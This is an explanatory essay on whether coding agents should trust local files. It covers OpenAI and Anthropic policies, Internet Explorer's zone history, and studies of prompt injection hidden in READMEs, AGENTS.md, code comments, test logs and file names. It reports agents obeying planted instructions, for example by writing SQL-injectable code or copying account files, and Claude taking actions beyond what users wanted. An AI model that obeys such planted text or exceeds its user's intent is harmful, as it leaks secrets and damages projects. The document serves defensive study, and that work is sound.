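# Should a coding agent trust the files it reads locally?

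## What a coding agent reads, and what trusting it can mean

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A developer describes a task in ordinary English, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Agents usually work inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and the history of changes to them.

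Much of what the agent reads in the project folder comes from elsewhere, even when the folder is on the developer's own machine. Most projects download dependencies, which are packages of code published by other people. Colleagues and outside volunteers contribute files, and the programs that build and test the project print pages of text each time they run. An agent that acts on a bad sentence in any of this can damage the project or leak its secrets, so people who build and use agents need some rule for how far to trust what the agent reads. The simplest rule is to trust local files but not the web. Whether that rule is sound depends on how an agent takes in text and on what it means to trust a file.

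### The agent loop

A language model only takes in text and produces more text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of frontier coding models, says the model "never acts on its own". The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out the actions. It starts by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives before producing its next output. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes the context as including a system prompt, with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. One tool might read a file and another might run a shell command. The context also includes the developer's request.

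Then a cycle starts. The model emits a tool call, which is text in a prescribed format that names a tool and its arguments. The call is only a proposal until the harness runs the tool, within the permissions the user has granted. The harness appends the result to the context, and the model uses the longer context to produce its next output. When an output contains no tool call, the harness takes it as the final answer and stops. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research agent called Ark whose complete loop takes 18 lines of code. Commercial products add much more around the loop, but Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle at the core of OpenAI's agent and notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

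Text stays in the context long after the agent needs it. In Codex, each new prompt within a task begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a file that the agent opened at step 3 is still in the context at step 40, when the model chooses whether to upload something. Codex condenses the history once it grows too long, but OpenAI designed the condensed version to preserve the model's understanding of the earlier conversation, so a file can still influence the model after its text is gone.

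The agent's tools usually act with the developer's access rights. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) call this ambient authority in *Authority Is Not a String*. The model only has to name a file or a command, and the harness acts on it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The sequence contains the developer's request, the contents of files and the output of commands, one after another. Special markers divide it into roles, which indicate whose text each stretch is and how much weight it should have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for the company's models, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction in it carries an authority level. But the markers are tokens too, and a model follows them only as far as it has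 been trained to.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much role markers and writing style affect the role a model assigns to text. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to each token. They trained them on identical web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the classifiers couldn't rely on writing style. Then they ran a short conversation about gardening through the model, including passages of the model's own reasoning. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in markers for user text. The role assigned to the passages therefore depended on their style, and the markers had little effect.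 The gardening test used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the paper reports the same pattern in others.

A more abstract argument comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, by means of one shared table. The word "write" gets the same vector in a developer's request as in a stranger's file. Suppose an observer must guess from such a vector whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

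½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time, and only a complete absence of overlap brings the error to zero. For the raw vectors some overlap is certain, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. For the model's later internal states, which also reflect the markers and the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. That makes the result a good deal weaker for real trained models than the paper's title suggests. It also leaves out systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may run.

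Engineers have dealt with systems that mix commands and data before. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the receiver. Moving the signals to a separate channel fixed this. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where ordinary data is expected, such as in a web form. Programmers now prevent it with queries that keep commands and data separate. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model does not separate commands from data and only predicts the next token.

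Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The name dates from 2022. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security study of eight coding agents, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker adds to the user's input or the system prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in content that the model takes in later. In David C's example of indirect injection, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. Attacks are becoming subtler than that crude command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the plausible lies that con artists tell people.

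### A failing test

Suppose a developer maintains a small web service that takes bookings for a sports hall. A test, which is a short program that checks whether the code behaves as it should, has started to fail because a booking made just before midnight is recorded on the wrong day. The developer asks an agent to fix it.

The agent reads AGENTS.md, which contains the project maintainers' instructions for agents. It runs the tests and reads their log. It opens a colleague's source file for handling dates, then the README (introductory documentation) of the date library that file uses. It edits the colleague's file, installs a small time-zone package that the README recommends, and runs the tests again, which pass. It then commits the change to the project's history and pushes the commit to the team's shared server.

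Everything the agent read was on the developer's machine when it read it. The authors are another matter.

| Item | Likely author | Who else could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | The developer | Anyone whose text the developer pasted into it |
| AGENTS.md | The project's maintainers | Any contributor whose change the team accepted; a coding agent; a software tool that writes its own block into the file |
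| The source file for dates | The colleague | Other contributors; a coding agent working for any of them; the author of any code the colleague copied |
| The date library's README | The library's maintainers | Outside contributors to the library; anyone who has taken over a maintainer's account |
| The test log | The authors of the test program and of the tests | The author of any code that runs during the tests, including the dependencies of dependencies; anyone whose data the tests load |
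| The time-zone package | Its maintainers | Their contributors; the authors of the packages it brings along; anyone able to publish under its name |

The row for AGENTS.md may look too suspicious, since teams write this file expressly for their agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories, of which 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or its Claude equivalent, CLAUDE.md, in their top folder. Zarzycki treated the two files in a repository as one set of instructions and found that projects had edited 81.8% of the sets after creating them. Of the 106,279 commits that touched the files, 24.5% carried the mark of a coding agent, which is probably an undercount because many tools leave no mark. In 1.6% of the sets, a tool had inserted a block of its own. The development server of Next.js, a web framework, had done so in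 44 projects to warn models that the framework might differ from what they learned in training. None of this is sinister, but it means that the team has often written only part of the instructions in these files.

Coding agents also give instruction files privileged treatment. In all eight agents that Lee and colleagues examined, the harness automatically loaded these files from the project folder into the model's context, and in seven it did so without notifying the user. Lee and colleagues therefore classify a hostile instruction file as direct injection, on a par with tampering with the user's own request.

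Of these items, the log is the hardest to trace to an author. Bouras and colleagues open their paper with a case much like the booking service. A developer asks for a fix to some failing tests, and a test data file, which a contributor planted or a compromised dependency brought in, prints an official-looking note in the output. According to the note, a signing key has changed and the source code needs the new one. The attacker holds the new key and could use it to forge login tokens. The agent cannot easily tell the note from a genuine message, because both arrive as lines of test output.

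### Four senses of trust

An agent can trust a file by obeying its instructions, believing its statements, running its code, or sending data to a destination it specifies. People tend to grant these permissions together, but the booking service shows why they should grant each one separately.

An agent obeys a file when it treats a sentence as an order just because the file contains it. The date library's README may be entirely correct, but that doesn't give its maintainers authority over the agent. They know how the library handles midnight, but they don't run the sports hall's bookings. If they advise all users to convert their stored dates to a new format, the agent learns what they recommend, not what the developer wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, likewise says that Claude should treat instructions in documents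 and tool results as information. The agent can still install the time-zone package that the README recommends, but any authority to do so comes from the developer's request.

An agent can follow a file's instructions without believing everything the file says. The team wrote AGENTS.md to direct agents, so the agent should follow its rule that every fix needs a new test. That rule still applies even if the same file says that the service stores all times in UTC, which stopped being true last spring when somebody changed the database. It is just as common for an agent to believe a source without taking instructions from it. Anthropic accepts that Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool, and an agent that doubted every error message would struggle to fix anything.

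An agent can also do harm by believing a false statement, even when no order is involved. In the case of the forged key, an agent that never takes orders from a log could still make the change, because the developer had asked for a working build and the agent accepted as fact that the key was new. A ban on obeying files therefore doesn't settle which statements in them an agent should act on.

Running code is another separate permission. The team holds a valid licence for the date library, chose it deliberately, and runs it for every booking. But the team chose the library to calculate dates, so a comment in its source addressed to coding agents gains no authority from that choice. Permission to run code also allows more than it seems to. Installing a package can mean that "foreign code runs with your privileges", as UT Austin's teaching slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* put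 it. Bouras and colleagues point out that pytest, a common program for testing Python code, loads the project's own modules to test them, so an agent with permission to run the tests also has permission to run whatever those modules contain.

The last kind of trust concerns where the agent sends data. The README gives an address for sending bug reports to the library's maintainers. If the tests use a copy of real bookings, a log sent there will disclose customers' names and telephone numbers. The maintainers have no claim to that data, even though the address is genuine, they are honest, and their code already runs in the service. The final push also depends on this kind of trust, since the agent sends the team's code to whatever server is listed in the repository's settings. The slides give a good reason to treat sending more strictly than editing, which is that a developer can undo a bad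 edit but "disclosure has no undo". Security engineers use the term "sink" for an action that untrusted data must not control, such as uploading a file or running a command.

Bouras and colleagues class all command output as untrusted, while Anthropic lets Claude trust the output of a good tool. An agent could follow both, because they use "trust" in different senses. Bouras and colleagues are concerned with authority, and hold that nothing in the output may widen what the agent can do. Anthropic's remark is about belief in what the output says.

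### Trust by location and trust by provenance

Location-based trust means deciding how much to trust content based on where it is stored or where the agent read it. The usual rule is to trust the project folder and the output of local programs, but not web pages. This is attractive because a harness needs only a file's path to apply the rule. In the booking session, however, the rule gives every item the same level of trust, so a README written by strangers is trusted as much as the team's own instructions. The UT Austin slides list common misunderstandings of agent safety, including the idea that text in a downloaded repository is safe to follow.

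A rule that assigns trust by location can also be too cautious. Under Bouras and colleagues' rule, the agent trusts the developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings, and distrusts everything that comes from the repository or from a command. This is much safer, but the agent then trusts the colleague's carefully reviewed source file no more than the strangers' README.

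A file's location carries some information about who wrote it, because places differ in who can write to them. Lee and colleagues found that two of their eight agents kept their memory (the notes they carry from one session to the next) outside the project folder, where an attacker who controlled only the project's files could not reach it. A location that only one person can write to identifies a file's author, but a repository doesn't, because it is designed for many people to write to.

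Provenance-based trust means deciding whether to trust content based on the record of who wrote it, how it got there and who approved it. For AGENTS.md, the repository's history can supply much of that record, including which account made each change and often who reviewed it. The README came with a numbered release of the date library, and quite possibly nobody on the team has read it. Using these two records, an agent could follow AGENTS.md and believe what the README says about dates, without sending anything to the library's maintainers.

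The record alone is not enough to make these decisions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, distinguishes between provenance, which establishes where something came from, and credentials, which declare what it may do. It also cautions that an agent's provenance cannot prove why the agent acts as it does. Likewise, a reliable record that a certain maintainer published the README is little evidence of whether that maintainer meant well.

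The record must also come from outside the content. A claim in the README that the company's security team has given its approval is just more text in the same stream, and Ye and colleagues found that plain statements about who is speaking can influence the role a model assigns to a passage. So the harness has to keep the record where nothing the model reads can change it. Even then, the test log is hard to label. Its lines may come from the test program, the colleague's code, the date library and a customer's booking, but the harness receives them as one block of text with no authors attached. A cautious labeling system would have to trust the whole block only as much as its least trustworthy line.

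## The argument for trusting local files, premise by premise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should treat the text they read. Both companies give some weight to where a file is stored, but for different purposes.

### Two published policies

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model must treat any instructions in them as information. A coding agent reads files through tools, so this default covers every file in the project. Users can override it by delegating authority to a source, even implicitly. When a user asks for a new feature, OpenAI expects the model to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as a clarification, which applies when following the text fits the user's intent and avoids unintended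 side effects.

Implicit delegation doesn't cover every instruction in a file. The model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. A developer can also delegate authority over only one kind of instruction. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a shop tells its customer-service model to use a customer's saved preferences as a guide to style. The preferences ask the model to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should add the thank-you but not grant the discount, because the shop delegated authority only over style.

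Location matters when the model judges whether an instruction is relevant. OpenAI tells the model to consider which tool call produced the text, and how much the user probably knows about the text and controls it. For example, an AGENTS.md file checked into the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. That ranking is sensible, but it is based on the user's knowledge and control, and location is only a proxy for those. The proxy fails in the booking service, because the date library's README is on the developer's own disk, but the developer doesn't control it and may never have opened it.

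OpenAI has since revised the document. The latest edition, introduced on October 29, 2026, in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganizes the guidance around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". But OpenAI moved its rule about controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. It also made manipulation by third parties a separate category in the list of risks. The document describes intended behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the text usually aims up to three months ahead of the current models, which do not yet follow it fully.

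Anthropic uses location mainly to decide what the agent may do. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent works without asking for routine permission, and a second model, the classifier, blocks actions it judges dangerous. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier by default trusts only the working directory and the repository's configured remotes, which are the servers the project exchanges its history with. It treats any other destination as a place where data might leak. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that edits inside the project skip the classifier, and that the agent may install packages already declared in the project's manifest, its list of dependencies. The classifier should block the agent from running code cloned from an outside repository.

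A separate probe scans the text of project files, along with web pages and shell output, for attempts to hijack the agent before that text enters the context. If something looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning. Anthropic justifies allowing edits to project files without a check by noting that developers can review them in the version history and catch mistakes afterwards, a reason that doesn't depend on who wrote the files.

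CLAUDE.md is an exception. The classifier reads the same CLAUDE.md content that Claude loads, so a sentence in the repository can steer both the agent and the model that checks it. Yet the classifier ignores any auto-mode rules in the project's own settings files, which sit in the same folder, because, as Anthropic points out, a repository could otherwise supply its own permissions. Anthropic's example of a useful line in CLAUDE.md is a prohibition on force-pushing, which means overwriting the shared history. A stranger gains little by adding prohibitions to a project, but could gain more by adding a permission to CLAUDE.md.

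In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, including some pushes to untrusted remotes. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions, a small sample, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the probe, so it is hard to tell how effective the scan of local text is.

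Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which shares the Model Spec's default, gives the example of a user who shares an email that contains instructions. Claude shouldn't follow those instructions directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding what to do based on what the people it works for have asked. The constitution also says that Claude's trust in any information channel should depend on how easily someone could tamper with it, and that Claude should never assume a channel is fully secure. By that test, Claude should trust a project folder only to the extent that few people can influence its contents.

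### The four premises

Neither company argues that an agent should trust a file simply because it is local. Many developers seem to assume it all the same, and a reasonable argument lies behind the assumption:

1. The user chose this folder.
2. Choosing a folder implies vetting what is in it.
3. The vetting stays valid.
4. Outsiders cannot easily write to the folder.

Therefore an agent may treat text in the folder much as it would treat the user's own words. The premises about choice and vetting connect the files to the user's judgment, and the other two premises maintain that connection over time. Because the conclusion covers every file in the folder, each premise must be true of all of them.

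### Did the user choose the files?

Developers deliberately choose the folder in which they start an agent, whereas a web page may reach the agent only because a search engine ranked it highly. Some tools even ask developers to confirm that they trust a folder when they first open it. A developer who wants a change to a project presumably wants it to fit the project's conventions, and OpenAI's implicit delegation to AGENTS and README files is a fair reading of that wish.

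But the developer chose only the project. Somebody on the booking team picked the date library, perhaps two years ago, and probably nobody on the team picked the packages it depends on. The usual JavaScript package manager installs the library and those packages in a subfolder of the project, so the folder the developer chose can contain far more text by strangers than by the team.

Sometimes the agent chooses what gets installed. In the booking session it installed a time-zone package because a README recommended it, and from then on that package's files were as local as the team's own. Anthropic's classifier sensibly treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A rule based on location can't make this distinction, because a file's path looks the same whether a person or an agent put the file there.

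### Does choosing imply vetting?

There is a strong case for trusting local files, at least those that come with dependencies. A team that installs a library lets it run code with the developer's privileges, which gives it far more power than having its README read. A careful team will have checked the library's reputation, its maintainers and perhaps its source before installing it. If the maintainers wanted to do harm, they could put malicious code in the library, so it can seem odd to worry about the text that comes with it.

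But some people who can change a project's prose can't change its code. A volunteer who corrects a README or translates a manual may never get a line of code accepted, and a reviewer who would question every line of a new function may only skim a documentation fix. Customers of the booking service can't change its code at all, but if the tests use copies of real bookings, text the customers wrote can reach the agent through the log. The agent may also have more access than the code it works on. A team can run the library in an isolated test environment with no passwords in it, while the agent that reads the library's README may have the developer's full access.

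Approval is also weaker evidence of vetting than it seems. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of those requests may well have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does suggest that a click on "yes" is little evidence that anyone looked. A developer who confirms trust in a whole folder vouches for thousands of files with one such click.

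Even a thorough review may not have covered the risks of letting an agent read the code. A developer who examined the date library in 2021 wanted to know whether it calculated dates correctly, and perhaps whether it contained malicious code. Asking whether a comment in the source might mislead a language model would have seemed strange then. The team can still rely on that review when running the library, but it is a poor reason to let an agent follow instructions in the library's files.

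### Does the vetting last?

Here local files have an advantage over web pages. The owner of a page can change it between visits or show different visitors different content. A file on disk stays the same until a program changes it, and developers can record the exact version of each dependency so that every machine installs the same one. If somebody has read version 3.1 of the library's README, an agent that opens that version gets the same text.

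A project's files rarely stay as they were when someone vetted them. Developers pull in their colleagues' changes each morning and upgrade packages to get security fixes. Some repositories contain submodules, which are other repositories embedded at a particular point in their history, and a one-line change in the outer project can replace all of a submodule's files. Build tools regenerate files every time they run. Any of these events can change a file's content without changing its path, so an agent that trusts the file because of its location may be trusting content that the original vetting didn't cover.

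In a similar case in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks the model to follow the IT department's new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now tells readers to disable two-factor authentication and give administrative rights to outside accounts. The model should point this out and ask for confirmation before changing anything, even though the user named the page and it is internal to the company. The example would teach more if the planted instructions were less obviously malicious. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026, saying their right answers are too obvious to help with difficult cases.

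The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec contains a better way to handle stale approval. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, describes a new section on how models should use memories, files and tool results. A model should weigh their usefulness against the risk that they are out of date or that it has misread them. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first when the payee's bank details have changed. The user approved payments to a known account, so the approval lapses when the account changes. Similarly, an agent could rely on the version of a dependency's README that somebody reviewed and judge the next version afresh.

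### Can outsiders write there?

Anyone can put up a web page in minutes. To get text into the booking service's repository, an outsider has to get a maintainer to accept a contribution, take over an account, or publish a package that the team installs. All of these take more effort than putting up a web page, and most leave a record. Hostile text is therefore probably less common in established repositories than on the open web.

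This premise depends heavily on the word "easily," however. An outsider can't write directly to the developer's disk, but the team's routine work puts outsiders' text there every day. Open-source projects accept contributions from people the maintainers have never met, usually through pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can merge into the project with a click). After the merge, the stranger's text sits in the same file as the maintainer's, and the agent reads both from the same path.

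A folder also gathers many small risks into one. Let *p* be the chance that a given package releases a version with hostile text in a given year, and suppose that a project installs *n* packages whose risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an invented *p* of 1 in 10,000 and 400 packages, this comes to about 3.9%, or roughly one project in 25 each year. Real risks are unlikely to be independent, since one attacker may take over several packages at once, but the risk still rises with the number of packages. A developer could reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a single README, but anyone who gives the whole folder one level of trust has to justify that level against the 3.9%, even though nearly all the files are harmless.

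The premises are therefore strongest for a small folder that one person fills and rarely changes, and weaken as a project takes in more work from others. Bouras and colleagues respond by treating all repository content as untrusted.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the agent reads the date library's README on the web, then clones the library, copying its repository to the developer's disk, and reads the file again. The text is identical, but an agent that trusts files by location would ignore the README's instructions the first time and might follow them the second. Cloning does add evidence if the developer did it, because people clone projects they mean to use, and this makes the README more relevant to the task. But the developer would have supplied the same evidence by telling the agent to use the library and read about it online. If the agent cloned the library on its own initiative, there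 is no new evidence. OpenAI's criterion of knowledge and control handles this case better than its ranking of files and web pages, since the developer knows and controls the README to the same degree in both places. Anthropic's default block on running code cloned from outside repositories likewise doesn't treat the code as more trustworthy because it is on the local disk.

The location rule is strongest when the user wrote the whole project alone. If a student has typed every line of a small program and installed nothing, all four premises hold, and an agent that distrusted the student's notes would only be a nuisance. A rule based on provenance gives the same answer, because the author and the user are the same person. The two rules give different answers once the student pastes in a function from a forum or installs a package. They also do so if the program downloads data and prints it,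 since an agent that runs the program will then read text that the student never saw.

Keeping a repository private restricts who can read it, which is why companies often regard it as safe, but it is much weaker evidence of who wrote the contents. A private project may include copies of open-source libraries and test data taken from customers' messages. It may also have hundreds of employees who can change the code but aren't authorized to direct a colleague's agent to upload it. Anthropic applies a similar limit in auto mode. The classifier accepts a private repository as a destination for confidential material, but never treats its privacy as a reason to allow secrets or personal data there.

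A mistake also does the most harm in a private repository. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent in a company repository normally has the private data and the outside communication. If some of the repository's files contain strangers' text, the agent has all three from the start, even if it stays off the web. A company that counts local files as trusted may overlook this exposure and conclude that the agent is safe. Even when a model is given a correct ranking of sources, of the kind OpenAI gives its models, it may apply the ranking unevenly, given how little role markers mattered in the experiments of Ye and colleagues.

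The last case concerns a file that the agent wrote itself. On Monday it reads a web page about time zones and saves a summary in the project folder. On Tuesday a new session opens the summary. The user chose the folder, only the agent wrote to it, and nobody has changed the file since, so the summary counts as the project's own under the location rule. Anything false or hostile that the agent copied from the page is now trusted because it was saved locally. In auto mode, Monday's edit would skip the classifier because it lies inside the project, although the probe would scan the text on both days. Anthropic's documentation addresses the general problem in one setting. When the classifier decides where confidential material may go, it does not treat content that the agent first read outside the repository as the repository's own work. To apply such a rule on Tuesday, the harness would need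 a record from Monday of where the summary came from.

### How Internet Explorer stopped trusting the local disk

Microsoft faced much the same problem twenty years earlier. From 1997 its browser, Internet Explorer, sorted every page into a security zone based on its address, and each zone had its own limits on what a page could do. The settings window showed four zones, for the open internet, the local network, sites the user trusted and sites the user wanted to restrict. A fifth zone, Local Machine, was missing from that window and covered pages stored on the computer's disk, except the browser's temporary copies of web pages.

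Internet Explorer placed few restrictions on pages in the Local Machine zone. Their scripts could use ActiveX controls, small programs a page could load, to do things it would never have allowed a website to do, such as changing files or starting other programs. This made sense at first because most web-style pages on a disk were help files and parts of installed software, which needed those powers. The user had chosen to install the software, and outsiders couldn't write to the disk.

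Attackers then looked for ways to make their own pages count as local. Some managed to get a page saved where they could later open it, and others found flaws that made the browser run a remote page under the local zone's rules. In the Download.Ject attack of June 2004, a group that had broken into a number of web servers used such flaws to install malicious software on visitors' computers. Visitors only had to open an ordinary website that the group had tampered with. Each of these flaws was far more serious because the browser gave nearly every permission to a page it treated as local.

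Microsoft withdrew the trust in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. Under the new Local Machine Zone Lockdown, Internet Explorer stopped scripts and ActiveX controls in local pages from running unless the user allowed them from a warning bar. Other programs that used the browser's components had to opt in to the lockdown. Local pages were now more restricted than pages on the internet, which broke some legitimate local pages, such as manuals on CDs. Microsoft let their authors add a comment marking a page as content from the internet, and the browser would then run it under the internet zone's less restrictive rules.

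That comment was one form of what Windows engineers call the Mark of the Web. Internet Explorer inserted a similar comment, with the original address, into web pages that users saved. The same service pack introduced a second form for any type of file. When a browser or mail program saves a download, Windows can attach a hidden record to the file, with a number for the zone it came from. Later versions of Windows often record the web address as well. The record is stored separately from the content, so the text of a document can't alter it. Windows uses the record to warn people before they run a downloaded program. Since 2022, Microsoft Office has also blocked macros (small programs inside documents) in files marked as coming from the internet.

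The mark survives only if every program that handles the file preserves it. Copying a file to a USB stick with an older disk format removes it. Some archive programs did not pass the mark to the files they extracted, and Windows did not pass it to the files inside downloaded disk images until an update in November 2022. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a file is the user's own.

A coding agent is harder to lock down than a browser in one respect. Internet Explorer ran each page's scripts itself, so it could check the page's zone whenever a script tried to do something. A model's output can depend on the text of many files, and the tool call that the harness receives doesn't identify the file that prompted it. The harness can still restrict the call, but it can take the file's origin into account only if it has tracked what the model read.

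Developers also tend to get their files by cloning projects with Git, the standard program for managing repositories, and cloned files arrive without the mark. If they downloaded the same project from GitHub as a ZIP archive in a browser, Windows would mark the archive, and its own unpacking tool would pass the mark on to the files. Git also copies the project's history, which names an author for every change, but Windows doesn't use that history when deciding whether to warn the user.

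## Instructions hidden in READMEs, code comments and dependencies

An attacker can inject prompts through a project's files if they can write somewhere in the project and the model obeys the text it finds there, even if the harness has no flaw.

### Where the text can sit

A repository has at least five places where instructions can be hidden. These places differ in who can write there, how the text reaches the model, and what a human reviewer is likely to notice.

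| Place | Who can write it | How it reaches the model | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| README | Any contributor whose change the maintainers accept | On demand, often when the agent looks for setup steps | One more setup step among many |
| Instruction file | The same contributors; any program that runs in the project folder | Automatically | Plain rules for agents, or nothing if a program changed the file after the review |
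| Source comment | Anyone whose code the team accepts | On demand; in some agents, automatically when the developer has the file open | A remark beside code that works |
| Documentation of a dependency | The dependency's maintainers and contributors | On demand | Usually just a new version number |
| File name | Anyone who can add a file to the project or to a repository embedded in it | Automatically in some agents, as part of a directory listing | An odd name in a list, or nothing if the file is in an embedded repository |

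The instruction file has the widest reach because its content stays in the prompt throughout the session, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes. An agent can also draft the file's first version after inspecting the repository, so some of its sentences may come from the README or comments.

File names can carry hidden instructions too, which is easy to overlook. Three of the eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied always included a listing of the workspace and all its subfolders in the prompt, so a sentence used as a file name could reach the model without anybody opening the file. In their example, the file sits in a submodule, where a third party chooses the names. Even a careful defense can wrongly treat file names as mere labels. Bouras and colleagues built a defense in which a model sees the names of the project's files, but not their contents, before it proposes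 what the agent may do. They did not test it with hostile file names.

### The same sentence in different files

*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the location of a planted instruction affects whether a coding agent obeys it. The researchers gave agents ten long coding tasks and planted an instruction to take one of seven unwanted actions, using the same wording in every file. They counted only the runs in which the agent read the instruction. GPT-5.4 obeyed it 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or TODO file as when it was in a code or data file. For comparison, the researchers also added the instruction to the end of the user's own request. The table shows the percentage of runs in which GPT-5.4 carried out four of the actions.

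| Unwanted action | User's request | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a list of all the project's files for later collection | 100 | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Add a database function that is open to SQL injection | 100 | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file to an accessible place | 100 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write a scholarship selector that favors certain minority groups | 100 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

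The other three actions, such as deleting the account file, were more openly destructive or suspicious. GPT-5.4 never carried them out when the instruction was in a README or TODO file, and did so in at most 2% of cases when it was in a code or data file. The kind of action therefore mattered at least as much as where the instruction appeared. The two actions GPT-5.4 performed most often also look the most like normal development work.

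Bouras and colleagues found a similar order with a different model, qwen3.5-flash, which repaired small Python projects. They planted text asking for steps that would be reasonable in some other maintenance task but that the repair didn't need. When all the agents in a run shared one set of permissions, the unwanted step went through in 11 of 15 runs with the text in AGENTS.md, 7 of 15 with it in the README, and 4 of 15 with it in a source comment. The exact order is uncertain because the samples are small and different sub-agents read the different files.

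Both results suggest that models already rank local files informally by what each file is usually for. People write READMEs and AGENTS.md to tell readers what to do, and models seem to give the text in these files more weight for that reason. The ranking has little to do with who wrote the file. In the booking service, the date library's README, which strangers wrote, would influence the agent more than a comment in the colleague's reviewed source file.

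Newer models did much better in Guo and colleagues' coding tests. Averaged over all the files and actions, the unwanted action succeeded 12.2% of the time with GPT-5.4 but 0.6% with GPT-5.6, and never with Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 67%, almost entirely from code and data files, because it opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its runs.

The near-zero scores may understate the risk, because the researchers used one fixed message throughout, and a model that resists one message can still follow a better one. In separate tests with office and banking tools, standard attack templates never worked on GPT-5.4, but text from an attacker model that the researchers had trained worked in 33.3% of cases.

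### Instruction files and READMEs in 2025

Two larger studies report much higher figures, but with models from the first half of 2025, which the AI companies have since replaced several times. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took five instruction files from a popular public collection, where developers look for ready-made rules, and matched each with a real open-source project. They then wrote 314 hostile instructions and added them to the files one at a time. The instructions were based on an open-source library of security tests and covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

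The researchers gave the poisoned projects to two editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and asked for a routine refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. They had turned on automatic approval, so the editors ran commands without asking. When Cursor chose its own model, it carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the planted instructions, depending on the project. The researchers also tested Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both editors on one project. Claude carried out 69.1% of the instructions in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, while Gemini carried out about 75% in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. The harness evidently made a difference, but both products are closed, so the study can't show which part of them was responsible.

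These percentages include incomplete attacks, because Liu and colleagues counted a success whenever the editor ran a command that matched the planted instruction, even if the command failed or stopped halfway. When they checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successes had carried out the whole action. The editor also ran commands with automatic approval, whereas a developer might have refused some of them. Many people work with automatic approval, so the test is fair, but the 84% figure applies to unattended agents.

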